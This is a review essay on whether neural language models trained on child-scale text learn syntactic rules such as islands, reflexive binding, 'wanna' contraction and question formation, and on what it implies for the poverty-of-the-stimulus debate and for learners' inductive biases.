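Language models trained on about as much text as Yang and colleagues' transformers do fairly well on grammar in general, so it is unlikely that those transformers failed on complex questions because they had learned little grammar of any kind. Bazin and colleagues report that ELC-BERT, a winner of the first BabyLM competition, scored 80% on the BLiMP minimal pairs after training on 10 million words and 85% after 100 million. GPT-BERT, from the second competition, scored 86% after training on 100 million words. For 10 million, Bazin and colleagues report 81% in their text but 71% in their table. People score about 90% individually and 96% when their judgments are combined.

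More text helps less and less. Another model, MiniBERTa, scored 59% with 1 million words, 73% with 10 million and 80% with 100 million.

The 2026 competition had not raised these scores by the summer. In May, the best English entry on the leaderboard scored 80.75% after training on about 100 million words, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The best Dutch and Chinese entries scored 81.7% and 78.6% on similar tests in those languages, after training on 50 million words each. In July, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reported a score of 71.2% with 10 million words. Its model nearly matched the competition's GPT-BERT baseline of 71.7% with less than half as many adjustable numbers. Under the 2026 rules, a model may still go through its 10 million words ten times (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026).

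Most of BLiMP covers core grammar, and almost any text contains evidence of that. But nativist arguments rely on rules for which children seem to hear little or no evidence.

### Islands, reflexives and "wanna"

Three such rules come up often besides question formation:

| Rule | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | When children show it | Sentences that directly reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | From about 3 for some islands | None identified |
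| Reflexives | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. | Between 3 and 6 | About 0.07% |
| "Wanna" | Who do you wanna kiss? | Who do you wanna laugh? | Shortly before 4 | None |

In "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?", "who" is understood as the object of "trust". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "trust" the gap. The two can be far apart, as in "What did the girl say that her brother thinks he likes?" But a gap cannot occur inside certain phrases, which the linguist John Ross named islands in 1967. Islands include adjuncts such as "after seeing Jack", clauses that begin with "whether", and noun phrases that contain a relative clause. For example, "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" is grammatical, but "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" is not, because its gap is inside the relative clause.

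Children hear gaps in many positions, but no grammatical sentence shows that a gap is impossible somewhere else. They therefore have to infer the restriction from what is missing or from other constructions. *What Exactly do Children Receive in Language Acquisition?* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect fillers and gaps automatically in CHILDES, in order to find out which ones children hear.

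A reflexive such as "herself" normally refers to something in its own clause, and the position of that thing in the syntax tree also matters. In "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", "himself" refers to the dad, and replacing it with "herself" would not make it refer to the girl. Sentences like "She hurt herself" teach a child little about this because they mention only one person.

The rule for contracting "want to" to "wanna" depends on the position of an unpronounced gap. In "Who do you want to kiss?", the gap comes after "kiss", so speakers can contract "want to". In "Who do you want to laugh?", "who" is the one laughing, and the gap falls between "want" and "to", which blocks the contraction. Children judge such sentences as adults do by three years and eleven months, although they may still make mistakes in their own speech.

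### Removing the direct evidence

Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench, a collection of 4,500 minimal pairs covering nine types of sentence, to test these three rules together with question formation. They trained transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models on mixtures of speech and simple writing. They made one version of each mixture without the sentences that directly reveal the rule for questions or reflexives, and another with such sentences put back at their natural rate. After filtering, they checked 1,000 suspicious sentences for each rule and found none that revealed the rule for questions and six that revealed the rule for reflexives.

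The transformers got these percentages of pairs right, averaged over three runs:

| Rule | 10M words, evidence removed | 10M, kept | 50M, removed | 50M, kept | 100M, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 |
| Question formation | 55.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 51.9 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 73.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 64.9 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 |

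Direct evidence made little difference to performance on questions or reflexives. For questions, removing it never changed the transformers' score by more than 1.5 points. The transformers stayed near chance on questions with or without it, which suggests that they could not use the direct evidence either. The small difference therefore doesn't show that indirect evidence is enough to learn the rule, and the dispute over how many sentences children hear that provide direct evidence hardly matters for a learner like this.

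The larger differences for "wanna" need another explanation, because there was no direct evidence about "wanna" to remove. Yang and colleagues suggest that filtering out other questions made questions with "wanna" more prominent. But the filters removed only about 0.3% of all sentences, and the LSTMs showed the opposite pattern, doing better on "wanna" when the evidence stayed in. Each condition had three runs, and scores often varied by more than ten points between runs, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

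The team also trained models on Wikipedia and concluded that the child-like mixtures worked better for questions, reflexives and "wanna". Their scores clearly support this only for "wanna", which appears in about one in 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. On questions, both kinds of neural network scored higher when trained on Wikipedia, at every size.

### What a model without phrases can get right

The averages hide large differences between types of sentence. These are the scores after 100 million words of the child-like mixture, along with those of GPT-5.4, a commercial model from OpenAI trained on vastly more text:

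| Type of sentence | Transformer | LSTM | 5-gram | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjunct island | 94.3 | 94.6 | 80.4 | 96.4 |
| "Whether" and similar islands | 84.9 | 91.7 | 75.0 | 93.6 |
| Relative-clause island | 65.4 | 62.1 | 36.2 | 96.4 |
| Question, "the man who did read the book" | 57.7 | 50.3 | 47.2 | 99.8 |
| Question, "the man who the boy did see" | 47.9 | 41.5 | 62.2 | 99.8 |
| Question, "the man the boy did see" | 50.0 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 96.8 |
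| Reflexive, own clause | 91.1 | 87.1 | 37.0 | 100 |
| Reflexive, position in the tree | 55.1 | 64.7 | 49.8 | 99.4 |
| "Wanna" | 92.1 | 82.1 | 73.6 | 91.6 |

The 5-gram model cannot represent clauses, yet it gets 80% of the adjunct islands right. "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" ends with "seeing" and a question mark, which is an unusual sequence in any sentence. Some of the "whether" pairs differ only in having "that" or "whether", and "that" is the more common word. A high score on these pairs therefore does not show that a model knows about islands, although the neural networks may still have used structure.

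Relative-clause islands are a better test, because the 5-gram model does worse than chance on them. Trained without the direct evidence, the transformer got 37% right after 10 million words and 65% after 100 million. The 65% score is some of the best evidence in the study that a network had learned more than short word sequences, but reaching it took far more text than a small child hears.

Reflexives show a similar split. In sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself", the model only has to match "herself" to the nearest noun. In the second type, the nearest noun is sometimes the right one, but in sentences like "The woman said that the man who likes the girl saw himself" it is the wrong one. If it is right half the time, a model that always used the nearest noun would get about 50% of the second type right. The transformer scored 91% on the first type and 55% on the second, which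 is close to what this shortcut predicts. The LSTM's 65% on the second type suggests that it had learned slightly more.

The "wanna" pairs test the contraction only indirectly. Because "want to" is much more common than "wanna", Yang and colleagues could not compare the two fairly. They instead compared sentences like "When do you wanna laugh?" and "Who do you wanna laugh?" A model could choose correctly because "when" goes better with "laugh" than "who" does. Such a model would also prefer "When do you want to laugh?" to "Who do you want to laugh?", although both are grammatical, but the pairs do not check for this.

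GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every type of sentence, which shows that the pairs have clear answers. It was asked which of two sentences was grammatical, whereas the smaller models' scores came from probabilities. GPT-2, an older model, is a closer comparison because it has the same design as the study's larger transformers but learned from 40 gigabytes of text. It got 79% of the questions and 95% of the islands right. The design can therefore learn much more about questions and islands from more text than it did from 100 million words.

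### Models and children compared

Yang and colleagues also collected results from earlier experiments with children. The last column shows their transformer after 50 million words with direct evidence included, near the upper end of estimates for a five-year-old:

| Rule | Younger children | Older children | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjunct islands | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) | 92% |
| Relative-clause islands | 55% (ages 3–4) | 93% (ages 4–5) | 51% |
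| Question formation | 38% (ages 3 to 4½) | 80% (ages 4½ to 6) | 54% |
| Reflexives | 58% (ages 4 to 4½) | 89% (ages 6 to 6½) | 62% |

The children had to produce sentences or act out meanings, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the models'. A child who forms 38% of complex questions correctly may have learned more than a model that picks the correct question from a pair 54% of the time, since guessing would yield 50%.

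The change with age is more informative. Children improve rapidly on three of these rules within a year or two. The transformer reached only 73% on reflexives after 100 million words, about 16 years of listening, and its score on questions did not improve. It did better on adjunct islands, but the 5-gram model also does well on them.

### Gaps that depend on other gaps

Before PoSH-Bench, the most detailed case against nativism in this area came from Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy. In 2024 they reported that several neural networks expect a gap after a filler, and expect it less inside islands. They concluded that a learner without linguistic biases could acquire these rules from text. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, replied with two patterns in which a second gap rescues the first:

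- **Parasitic gaps:** "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, but "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is not.
- **Across-the-board movement:** "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, but "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon" is not.

In both ungrammatical sentences, "you" fills the second gap and leaves the first one alone inside an island. Lan and colleagues generated thousands of such pairs and tested seven models on them. A model succeeded on a pair if it gave the grammatical word ("soon") even a slightly higher probability than the ungrammatical one ("you"). GPT-3, trained on the equivalent of about 10,000 years of listening, succeeded on 41% of the parasitic gaps and 72% of the across-the-board sentences. No other model exceeded 18% on the parasitic gaps or 30% on the across-the-board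 sentences.

Scores so far below 50% suggest that the models had a general preference for "you" after "annoy". A second measure allows for this:

preference = log P(soon) − log P(you)

A model now succeeds if its preference for omitting "you" is stronger after "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy" than after "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy", where "you" is correct. By this standard, GPT-3 and GPT-J, another large model, did well, but GPT-2 stayed below 80%. Models trained on CHILDES or Wikipedia did considerably worse.

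Lan and colleagues then investigated whether the learner or the text was to blame. They added 200 sentences with the relevant patterns to Wikipedia's roughly 90 million words and trained a transformer again:

| Measure | Parasitic gaps, before → after | Across-the-board, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| "Soon" more probable than "you" | 1.3% → 5.3% | 13.7% → 35.8% |
| Preference for "soon" higher after "who" | 14.4% → 65.5% | 56.7% → 97.2% |

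Lan and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that the original text was too poor. But the added sentences also began with "I know who John" or "I know that John", and shared some of the test sentences' verbs. The model could have learned that "who" near the start of such a sentence goes with "soon" near the end, and "that" with "you". They mention that a model could pass the second measure with such a shortcut. The low scores on the first measure after retraining also cast doubt on whether the model learned the rule. They ran the experiment only once because training took so long.

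Models trained on enough text seem to learn these patterns. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4's judgments of parasitic gaps were nearly perfect in English and good in Norwegian. The age at which people learn the patterns also matters, because a pattern that people master only as adults would not show that a small child's input is poor.

### A stricter test of islands

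A model can also pass a minimal pair because it dislikes a word for reasons unrelated to the rule. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore compared four versions of each sentence:

| | No gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| **No filler** | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | I know that the lion devoured at sunrise. (ungrammatical) |
| **Filler** | I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. (ungrammatical) | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise. |

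They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is high for unexpected words. The score is:

[S(filler, no gap) − S(no filler, no gap)] − [S(filler, gap) − S(no filler, gap)]

Suppose the four surprisals, in that order, are 12, 9, 6 and 10 (invented numbers). The score is then (12 − 9) − (6 − 10) = 7. It is positive because "what" made "the gazelle" more surprising and the gap less surprising. Inside an island, where "what" cannot go with a gap, the score should fall. A further test, the flip test, requires each effect to appear separately.

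A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words from the BabyLM corpus did not reliably learn the link between filler and gap in any construction. With 100 million words, the model learned it for objects, as in the lion example, and respected "whether" islands on one of two measures. With adjunct islands, it linked fillers to gaps but did not respect the island. Two BabyLM competition entries also learned only parts of the pattern, and even the original GPT-2 was inconsistent. Training for more passes over the text made the results worse overall.

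The same 100-million-word model passed a simpler test, in which ungrammatical sentences with adjunct islands only had to be more surprising than grammatical ones. This is a good reason not to treat the transformer's score of 94% on adjunct islands in PoSH-Bench as mastery. But Chang and colleagues used only 20 sets of sentences for each construction, so a model may have learned something that the test was too small to detect.

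They also added 100 sentences containing adjunct clauses to each training corpus, and saw slight improvement. They interpret the remaining failures as a sign that the models lack biases that people have. The experiment gives little support to this interpretation, because the corpora already contained between 4,000 and 20,000 such clauses, and none of the new sentences had a filler or a gap, so the models could not learn from them which gaps are allowed.

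### Do language models refute the nativist argument?

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023) that the success of language models undercuts the case for innate grammar, and Futrell and Kyle Mahowald made the same argument in 2025. These models learn to produce and judge complex sentences without being given grammatical rules.

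GPT-5.4's results support part of this. A learner without explicit rules of English can acquire these four rules well enough to judge nearly all the test pairs correctly, though linguists' writings in GPT-5.4's training text may have helped. This is strong evidence against the idea that no general method could ever learn the rules, but it provides little evidence about whether a child could learn them from a few tens of millions of words.

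Among models trained on about as much language as a child hears, the best evidence for the empiricists comes from other constructions. Rozner and colleagues tested whether models know that "so" is required in "It was so big that it fell over" but optional in "I was so certain that I saw you". Given one sentence of each kind with "so" hidden, GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words was more confident of "so" in the first kind about 94% of the time, compared with 85% when trained on 10 million words. The 100-million-word model also extended the pattern of "day upon day" to nouns it had never seen in that pattern, giving the hidden noun an average probability of 81%, compared with 18% for the 10-million-word model. These models generalize beyond the phrases they have read, but their text contained direct examples of both patterns, which is not the case for the rules governing islands and "wanna".

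Bazin and colleagues reply to Piantadosi, Futrell and Mahowald that the BabyLM results do not refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because models trained on child-sized amounts of text do not consistently perform like people. They add that these models tend to prefer superficial generalizations. One test measures this preference in cases where a model could have learned either a superficial rule, such as whether "the" comes before "a", or a grammatical one, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Scores run from −1 (always superficial) to 1 (always grammatical). ELC-BERT scored −0.01 when trained on 10 million words and 0.10 when trained on 100 million, and most other entries in the first BabyLM competition scored below zero.

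Bazin and colleagues' main conclusion fits the scores for questions, reflexives and relative-clause islands. It depends less on their standard of about 90%, which comes from adults and which children don't always meet. The older children in the question experiment got 80% right. On BLiMP as a whole, GPT-BERT scores only a few points below an individual adult, so the empiricists' position looks much stronger there than on the rules that nativists cite. Bazin and colleagues also stress that the models' failures do not show that innate grammar is necessary.

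Lan and colleagues go further and think it more likely that the text really does contain too little evidence. Their argument relies on treating current networks as rough stand-ins for a good general-purpose learner. *Some thoughts on Lan et al. 2024* (2025), a reading group's response, sympathises with the aim but questions whether networks can play this role without checks that they learn in a human-like way. The doubt is reasonable, because Perfors and colleagues' learner got complex questions right without direct evidence, though with the help of hand-written grammars. A network's failure on the same rule may therefore reflect how it learns rather than a lack of evidence in the text.

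Yang and colleagues take a position between these. Their evidence that 10 million words are enough to learn something about all four rules is weaker than the averages suggest. After training on 10 million words without direct evidence, the 5-gram model did better than the transformer on questions (61% against 56%) and about as well on "wanna" (77% against 78%). The transformer averaged 53% on reflexives, but it scored 61% on the easier type and 45%, below chance, on the harder one.

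The evidence that the models learn less efficiently than children is stronger, but the team does not settle on a reason. Children's input may contain information that these models cannot use, or children may bring more to the task than the kind of statistical learning the models do.

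## What the learner has built in

Anything children bring to the task that these models lack would be a further inductive bias. The models have biases too, so a model's success counts against linguistic nativism only if those biases do not amount to inborn grammar.

### Strong and weak, general and specific

Two properties of a bias matter for this question: how much it rules out, and whether it would help with anything besides language. They can vary independently:

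| | Useful only for language | Useful for other things too |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Grammars differ only in a fixed set of switches, such as whether verbs come before their objects | Two strings that share one context share all their contexts |
| Weak | Every phrase has a main word, which selects the rest of the phrase | Shorter descriptions are better than longer ones |

Clark and Lappin use Michael Collins's 1999 parser to show how little a weak bias has to specify. The parser assumes that sentences consist of nested phrases, that each phrase has a main word, and that this word selects the phrase's other parts. It has no setting for whether verbs come before their objects, but it learned the correct order and reached an F1 of about 88. Collins trained it on a treebank, where sentences are already labeled with their structure, so it isn't evidence of what a child could learn from speech.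 It does show that a learner doesn't need a built-in setting for every way in which languages differ.

Neural language models appear to assume even less. Bazin and colleagues describe universal grammar, the nativists' name for the inborn part of grammar, as a set of language-specific biases. They write that large language models "seemingly" have none. They are right to hedge, because a network's biases come from its design, starting weights and training method, and nobody has written them down as rules.

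### Are binary trees about language?

Many grammar induction programs consider only binary trees. This restriction excludes far fewer analyses than the rule that constituents cannot partly overlap. If any set of sequences of consecutive words in a ten-word sentence could be its constituents, there would be 2⁴⁴ possible analyses, or about 18 trillion. Banning partial overlap leaves 103,049, and also requiring each constituent to split into exactly two parts leaves 4,862.

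Binary branching on its own is a weak bias, and probably not one specific to language. It excludes no sentences, because every context-free grammar can be rewritten with two-part rules that generate the same strings. It does look specific to language under Berwick and colleagues' theory, in which the core of inborn grammar is an operation that joins two items, but programmers also have another reason to use it: it keeps the inside algorithm simple.

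The assumption that constituents nest is harder to classify. It is useful outside language, for arithmetic expressions and for the emoticons that Hol-PCFG learned from. But that does not show that children apply it to everything they hear and see, and a nativist could hold that they have it only for language.

### What the main learners assume

| Learner | Trees | Categories | Number of symbols | Preference for simplicity |
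|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Manning's constituent-context model | Binary | Word classes supplied, none for phrases | No phrase symbols | None |
| Bod's data-oriented parsing | Binary | None for phrases | No limit on stored subtrees | Fewest pieces per sentence |
| Clark and Eyraud's learner | Every way of cutting a string in two | Strings that share a context | Grows with the data | None |
| Perfors and colleagues' learner | Flat, sequential or nested | Word classes supplied | Differs between grammars | Shorter grammars |
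| Jin and Schuler's program | Binary, with limited depth | Learned | Fixed in advance | Few rules per category |
| Hol-PCFG | Binary | Learned | Fixed in advance, at 4,096 for phrases in its best version | None |
| Transformers and LSTMs | None | None | Fixed number of adjustable weights | None written in |

None of these learners starts with the order of verbs and objects, the rule for questions or a list of islands. However, a researcher chooses the number of symbols, and much of Hol-PCFG's accuracy depends on it. No one makes this choice for a child, so a full account of learning would have to explain where the number comes from.

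### Do these assumptions concede the argument?

Most of these programs have constituents built in, which nativists can count as inborn grammar. On that view, the programs' success supports nativism, because it shows how much a learner can do with the right built-in restriction.

Clark and Lappin reply that the restriction is far weaker than universal grammar as linguists have described it. This is convincing against the view that children are born with detailed principles and parameters, but not against nativism as Pearl defines it, which needs only one inborn bias specific to language. To answer Pearl's version, empiricists have to show that a learner can arrive at constituents from a general preference for simplicity. Perfors and colleagues showed this only for a choice among ready-made grammars.

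Clark and Lappin also cite evidence that people have the general abilities these programs rely on. In 1996 Jenny Saffran and colleagues played eight-month-old infants two minutes of continuous speech made of invented three-syllable words. Each syllable fully predicted the next within a word, but the probability of the next syllable fell to about a third across a word boundary. Afterwards, the infants could tell the words from other syllable sequences.

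In 2007 Susan Thompson and Elissa Newport ran a similar experiment on phrases. Adults heard artificial languages in which certain pairs of word classes formed phrases that could be repeated, left out or moved as units, so word classes predicted each other perfectly inside a phrase and less well across its edges. These adults learned the sentences and phrases better than a control group whose language allowed the same changes to word classes without regard to phrases. This is good evidence that people can use such statistics to find phrases. But the adults already spoke a language with phrases, so they may have expected to find some.

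### Changing the bias and keeping the text

The learners in the table differ in so many ways that comparing their scores can't show what any one bias contributes. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a small GPT-2, with about 30 million weights, on the same 10 million words with and without three added biases. They trained each version three times, with ten passes through the text each time.

The first bias came from training the model on brackets before it received any English. For 2,000 steps, it was trained on strings in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. Brackets of different kinds could cross, as in "( [ ) ]", so the strings were less strictly nested than phrases are. The idea comes from *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025), which reports that training on an artificial language first can help a model acquire a natural one.

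The second bias used parse trees. When a transformer predicts the next word, it gives each earlier word a weight, called attention. In this version, training pushed the model to give more weight to words that were nearby in the sentence's dependency tree, even if they were far away in the sentence itself.

The third was a preference for recent words that faded during training, to imitate a child's growing memory. The model reduced its attention score for each earlier word by

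rᵗ × (distance to the word), with r = 0.6

where t counts the passes through the text. When t is 1, a word five places back loses 3 points, which cuts its weight relative to the current word to about a twentieth. When t is 10, it loses 0.03 points, which makes almost no difference. Unlike putting easy sentences first, this tests Newport's "less is more" proposal directly.

On three broad collections of minimal pairs, including BLiMP and Zorro, the version with parse trees did best, followed by the versions with the fading preference. On the four rules that nativists cite, the differences between versions were much smaller and less consistent. Parse trees helped with questions and reflexives but not with islands. Brackets combined with the fading preference helped with islands.

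Yang and colleagues suggest that children may need several biases working together, or that other ways of building in the same biases would work better. Both are possible, but the experiment changed more than the biases. The parse trees came from a ready-made parser, and such parsers learn from annotated sentences, so the version with parse trees had information about English that was not in the 10 million words. This makes its weak results on the disputed rules more striking. The version with the fading preference processed the text at most 32 tokens at a time, instead of the standard 512, which may account for some of its gains.

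### A bias taught through artificial languages

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a network a precisely defined bias. They began with a prior over artificial languages, based on one by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi. The prior builds languages from a few basic operations, such as joining two parts, choosing between them or repeating one. For example, "A, then one or more C's, then F or B" describes a language that contains ACF and ACCB. Languages that need fewer operations are more probable.

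To transfer this prior, they put an LSTM through 25,000 rounds of the following procedure:

1. Draw a language from the prior, and draw training and test strings from the language.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training strings.
3. See what mistakes the copy makes on the test strings.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn this language better.

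The result is a set of starting weights from which the network can learn many such languages quickly. On 56 artificial languages, the network with these weights needed about as many examples as Yang and Piantadosi's Bayesian learner, while the same network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days per language, and the network took at most five minutes.

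This speed made it possible to train the network on 8.6 million words of speech to children from CHILDES. In the preprint, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report that the prepared network predicted new sentences only slightly better than an ordinary one, with a perplexity of 19.67 against 19.75. The benefit was larger with less text. Small networks trained on one thirty-second of the corpus had a perplexity of 51.2 with the preparation and 57.4 without it. This fits the idea that a bias matters most when the data leave many possibilities open.

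The gains on minimal pairs were small and came largely from sentences with repeated structures. In one example, the network had to distinguish "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue" from a version with an extra "was" after "book". Without such sentences, the advantage disappeared on one collection, where the two networks scored 73.3% and 73.2%. Since the prior includes an operation for repetition, this suggests that the training improved the network's handling of repetition rather than its grammar in general.

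Critics doubt that the network acquired a prior. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that this kind of preparation gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simplicity. Preparing a network on one well-chosen language could help as much as preparing it on 5,000.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method changes only where the network starts. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, whereas this network fits the data and stops after 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, its predictions for new strings got worse, most clearly in languages where few of the test strings had occurred in training.

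They also object to the original score, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. They trained the network on 1,000 strings from the language in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. The longest training string had 16 of each. The network got a perfect score on the frequent strings, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 of each. With 100,000 training strings, the limit was 45. The Bayesian learner has no such limit because it had found the rule.

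This criticism counts strongly against the claim that the network holds a Bayesian prior. It counts less against the network as a model of children, who also fail on deeply nested sentences, though at two or three levels rather than 38. What the prior assumes matters more for the debate about innateness. The prior doesn't contain nouns, verbs or islands, but its operations were inspired by the structure of human languages, so calling it domain-general would need an argument. McCoy and Griffiths do not take sides on this, but propose giving different networks different biases and comparing how they learn from the input children receive.

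### Preferences that come from the text

A bias can also develop during training. One way to measure this is MSGS, the test from *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) on which most entries in the first BabyLM competition scored below zero. Researchers train a language model further to sort sentences into two groups, using examples where a superficial rule and a grammatical rule give the same answer. They then test it on sentences where the two rules give different answers. The 20 ambiguous tasks pair four grammatical features, such as the form of the main verb, with five superficial ones, such as sentence length or capital letters.

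According to the paper's subtitle, the language model RoBERTa "eventually" acquires a preference for grammatical rules. The model learns this preference from its training text rather than having it built in, which supports Pearl's warning against assuming that any bias a learner already has is inborn.

A built-in preference for nested structure did not reliably have the same effect in models trained on much less text. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) tested two models with such a preference. They relied on grammar more than an ordinary model did when the competing cue was a word's position, but less in two tasks where the competing cue was the choice of words such as "the". A learner that can represent phrases evidently does not always use them when an easier cue is available.

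### Can a learner be too powerful?

A learner can also have too little built in, and Chomsky and others raise this objection to language models. Human languages resemble each other in many ways, and some conceivable rules, such as one that places a word by counting, seem to occur in none of them. If a model would learn a language with such a rule as easily as English, it cannot explain why no such languages exist. In a 2023 article, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that these models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

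Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by turning the English BabyLM corpus into artificial languages that they considered clearly impossible. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each, five times per language. GPT-2 reads "bookshelf" as three tokens, so most of the changes below apply to pieces of words:

| Change to English | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." |
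|---|---|
| New random order for each sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| One fixed order for all sentences of the same length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Fixed reordering within groups of three | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Reversed order | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |
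| Verb ending placed four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf -s . |

In the reversed languages, the team also inserted a marker at a random point. One version reversed only the words after it.

The models predicted ordinary English best and the random orders worst. The fixed orders for whole sentences were the next hardest, followed by the reorderings within small groups. Results for reversed English were much closer to those for ordinary English, and results for the languages with displaced verb endings differed very little from those for their control, in which the ending came straight after the verb.

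Kallini and colleagues therefore looked at the verb endings separately. The models expected the ending most strongly when it came straight after the verb. They also learned to expect it four places later, but less well, and they did better when the places were counted in tokens than in words. To find out where a model stored whether the subject was singular or plural, the team replaced some of its internal values for a singular subject with those for a plural one. All the models had developed the same kind of solution, passing this information from the subject to the place just before the ending. The control model reached nearly perfect accuracy on this test earlier in training than the others.

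These results refute the claim that such models learn all languages equally well. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 favours text in which words that predict each other are close together, and that people share this preference because they process speech as it arrives. If so, the bias is not specific to language. But the models did learn to count to four, and the differences were smallest for the rules that linguists find most interesting.

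The large differences are also less informative than they look. A sentence of nine tokens has 362,880 possible orders, so choosing one at random can add up to 18 bits of uncertainty that no learner could remove. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes a broader criticism, that language models learn many impossible languages just as well as real ones, and that the difficult ones are simply more complex or random. Reversal is a fairer test because it adds no randomness itself, and the gap there was small.

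Another objection concerns the verb endings. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) cites a reply by Tim Hunter, whose title states that Kallini and colleagues "do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones". Neither placing an ending straight after the verb nor placing it four words later requires knowledge of phrases. A better comparison would be between the counting rule and a rule that puts the ending after a whole phrase, however long.

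Tests on more languages have weakened the original result. *Anything Goes?* (2025) tested whether models learn each real language better than its own impossible variants, and whether they learn all real languages better than all impossible ones. The models' scores did not separate real from impossible languages when compared across languages. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that scores for each real language clustered with those for its own impossible variants, and that GPT-2 often learned the variant better. Scores are difficult to compare between languages because some texts are easier to predict than others, whatever the learner. Such differences are a weaker explanation for the cases in which GPT-2 learned a variant better than the original language.

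A newer paper, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), reports evidence for the opposite conclusion. GPT-2 reached a final loss of 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 on a version with an artificial rule for negation, and 1.81 on reversed sentences. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.83 means a perplexity of 2.3. Networks trained on speech to children reach about 20, so the experiment's text must have been unusually easy to predict, and the large gap may not carry over to ordinary language.

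Programs that learn explicit grammars would have difficulty with a different set of languages. Reversing the order of the parts in every rule of a PCFG produces a grammar that gives each reversed sentence the same probability the old grammar gave the original. A program with no preference for left or right branching should therefore learn reversed English just as easily as English. By contrast, an ending that always comes four words after the verb may fall in the middle of one phrase or beyond the end of another, so a PCFG would need many extra categories to describe it. By this criterion, the built-in trees would make the program more like the learner that nativists describe.

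A general method that learned a human language would refute the claim that none can, even if it could also learn impossible languages. Why languages resemble each other is a separate question, and the answer may lie outside the learner. Kallini and colleagues cite work by Michael Hahn and colleagues in which common patterns of word order emerge from a balance between simplicity and clarity in communication. Nobody has yet shown that such pressures also produce islands or the rule for questions.
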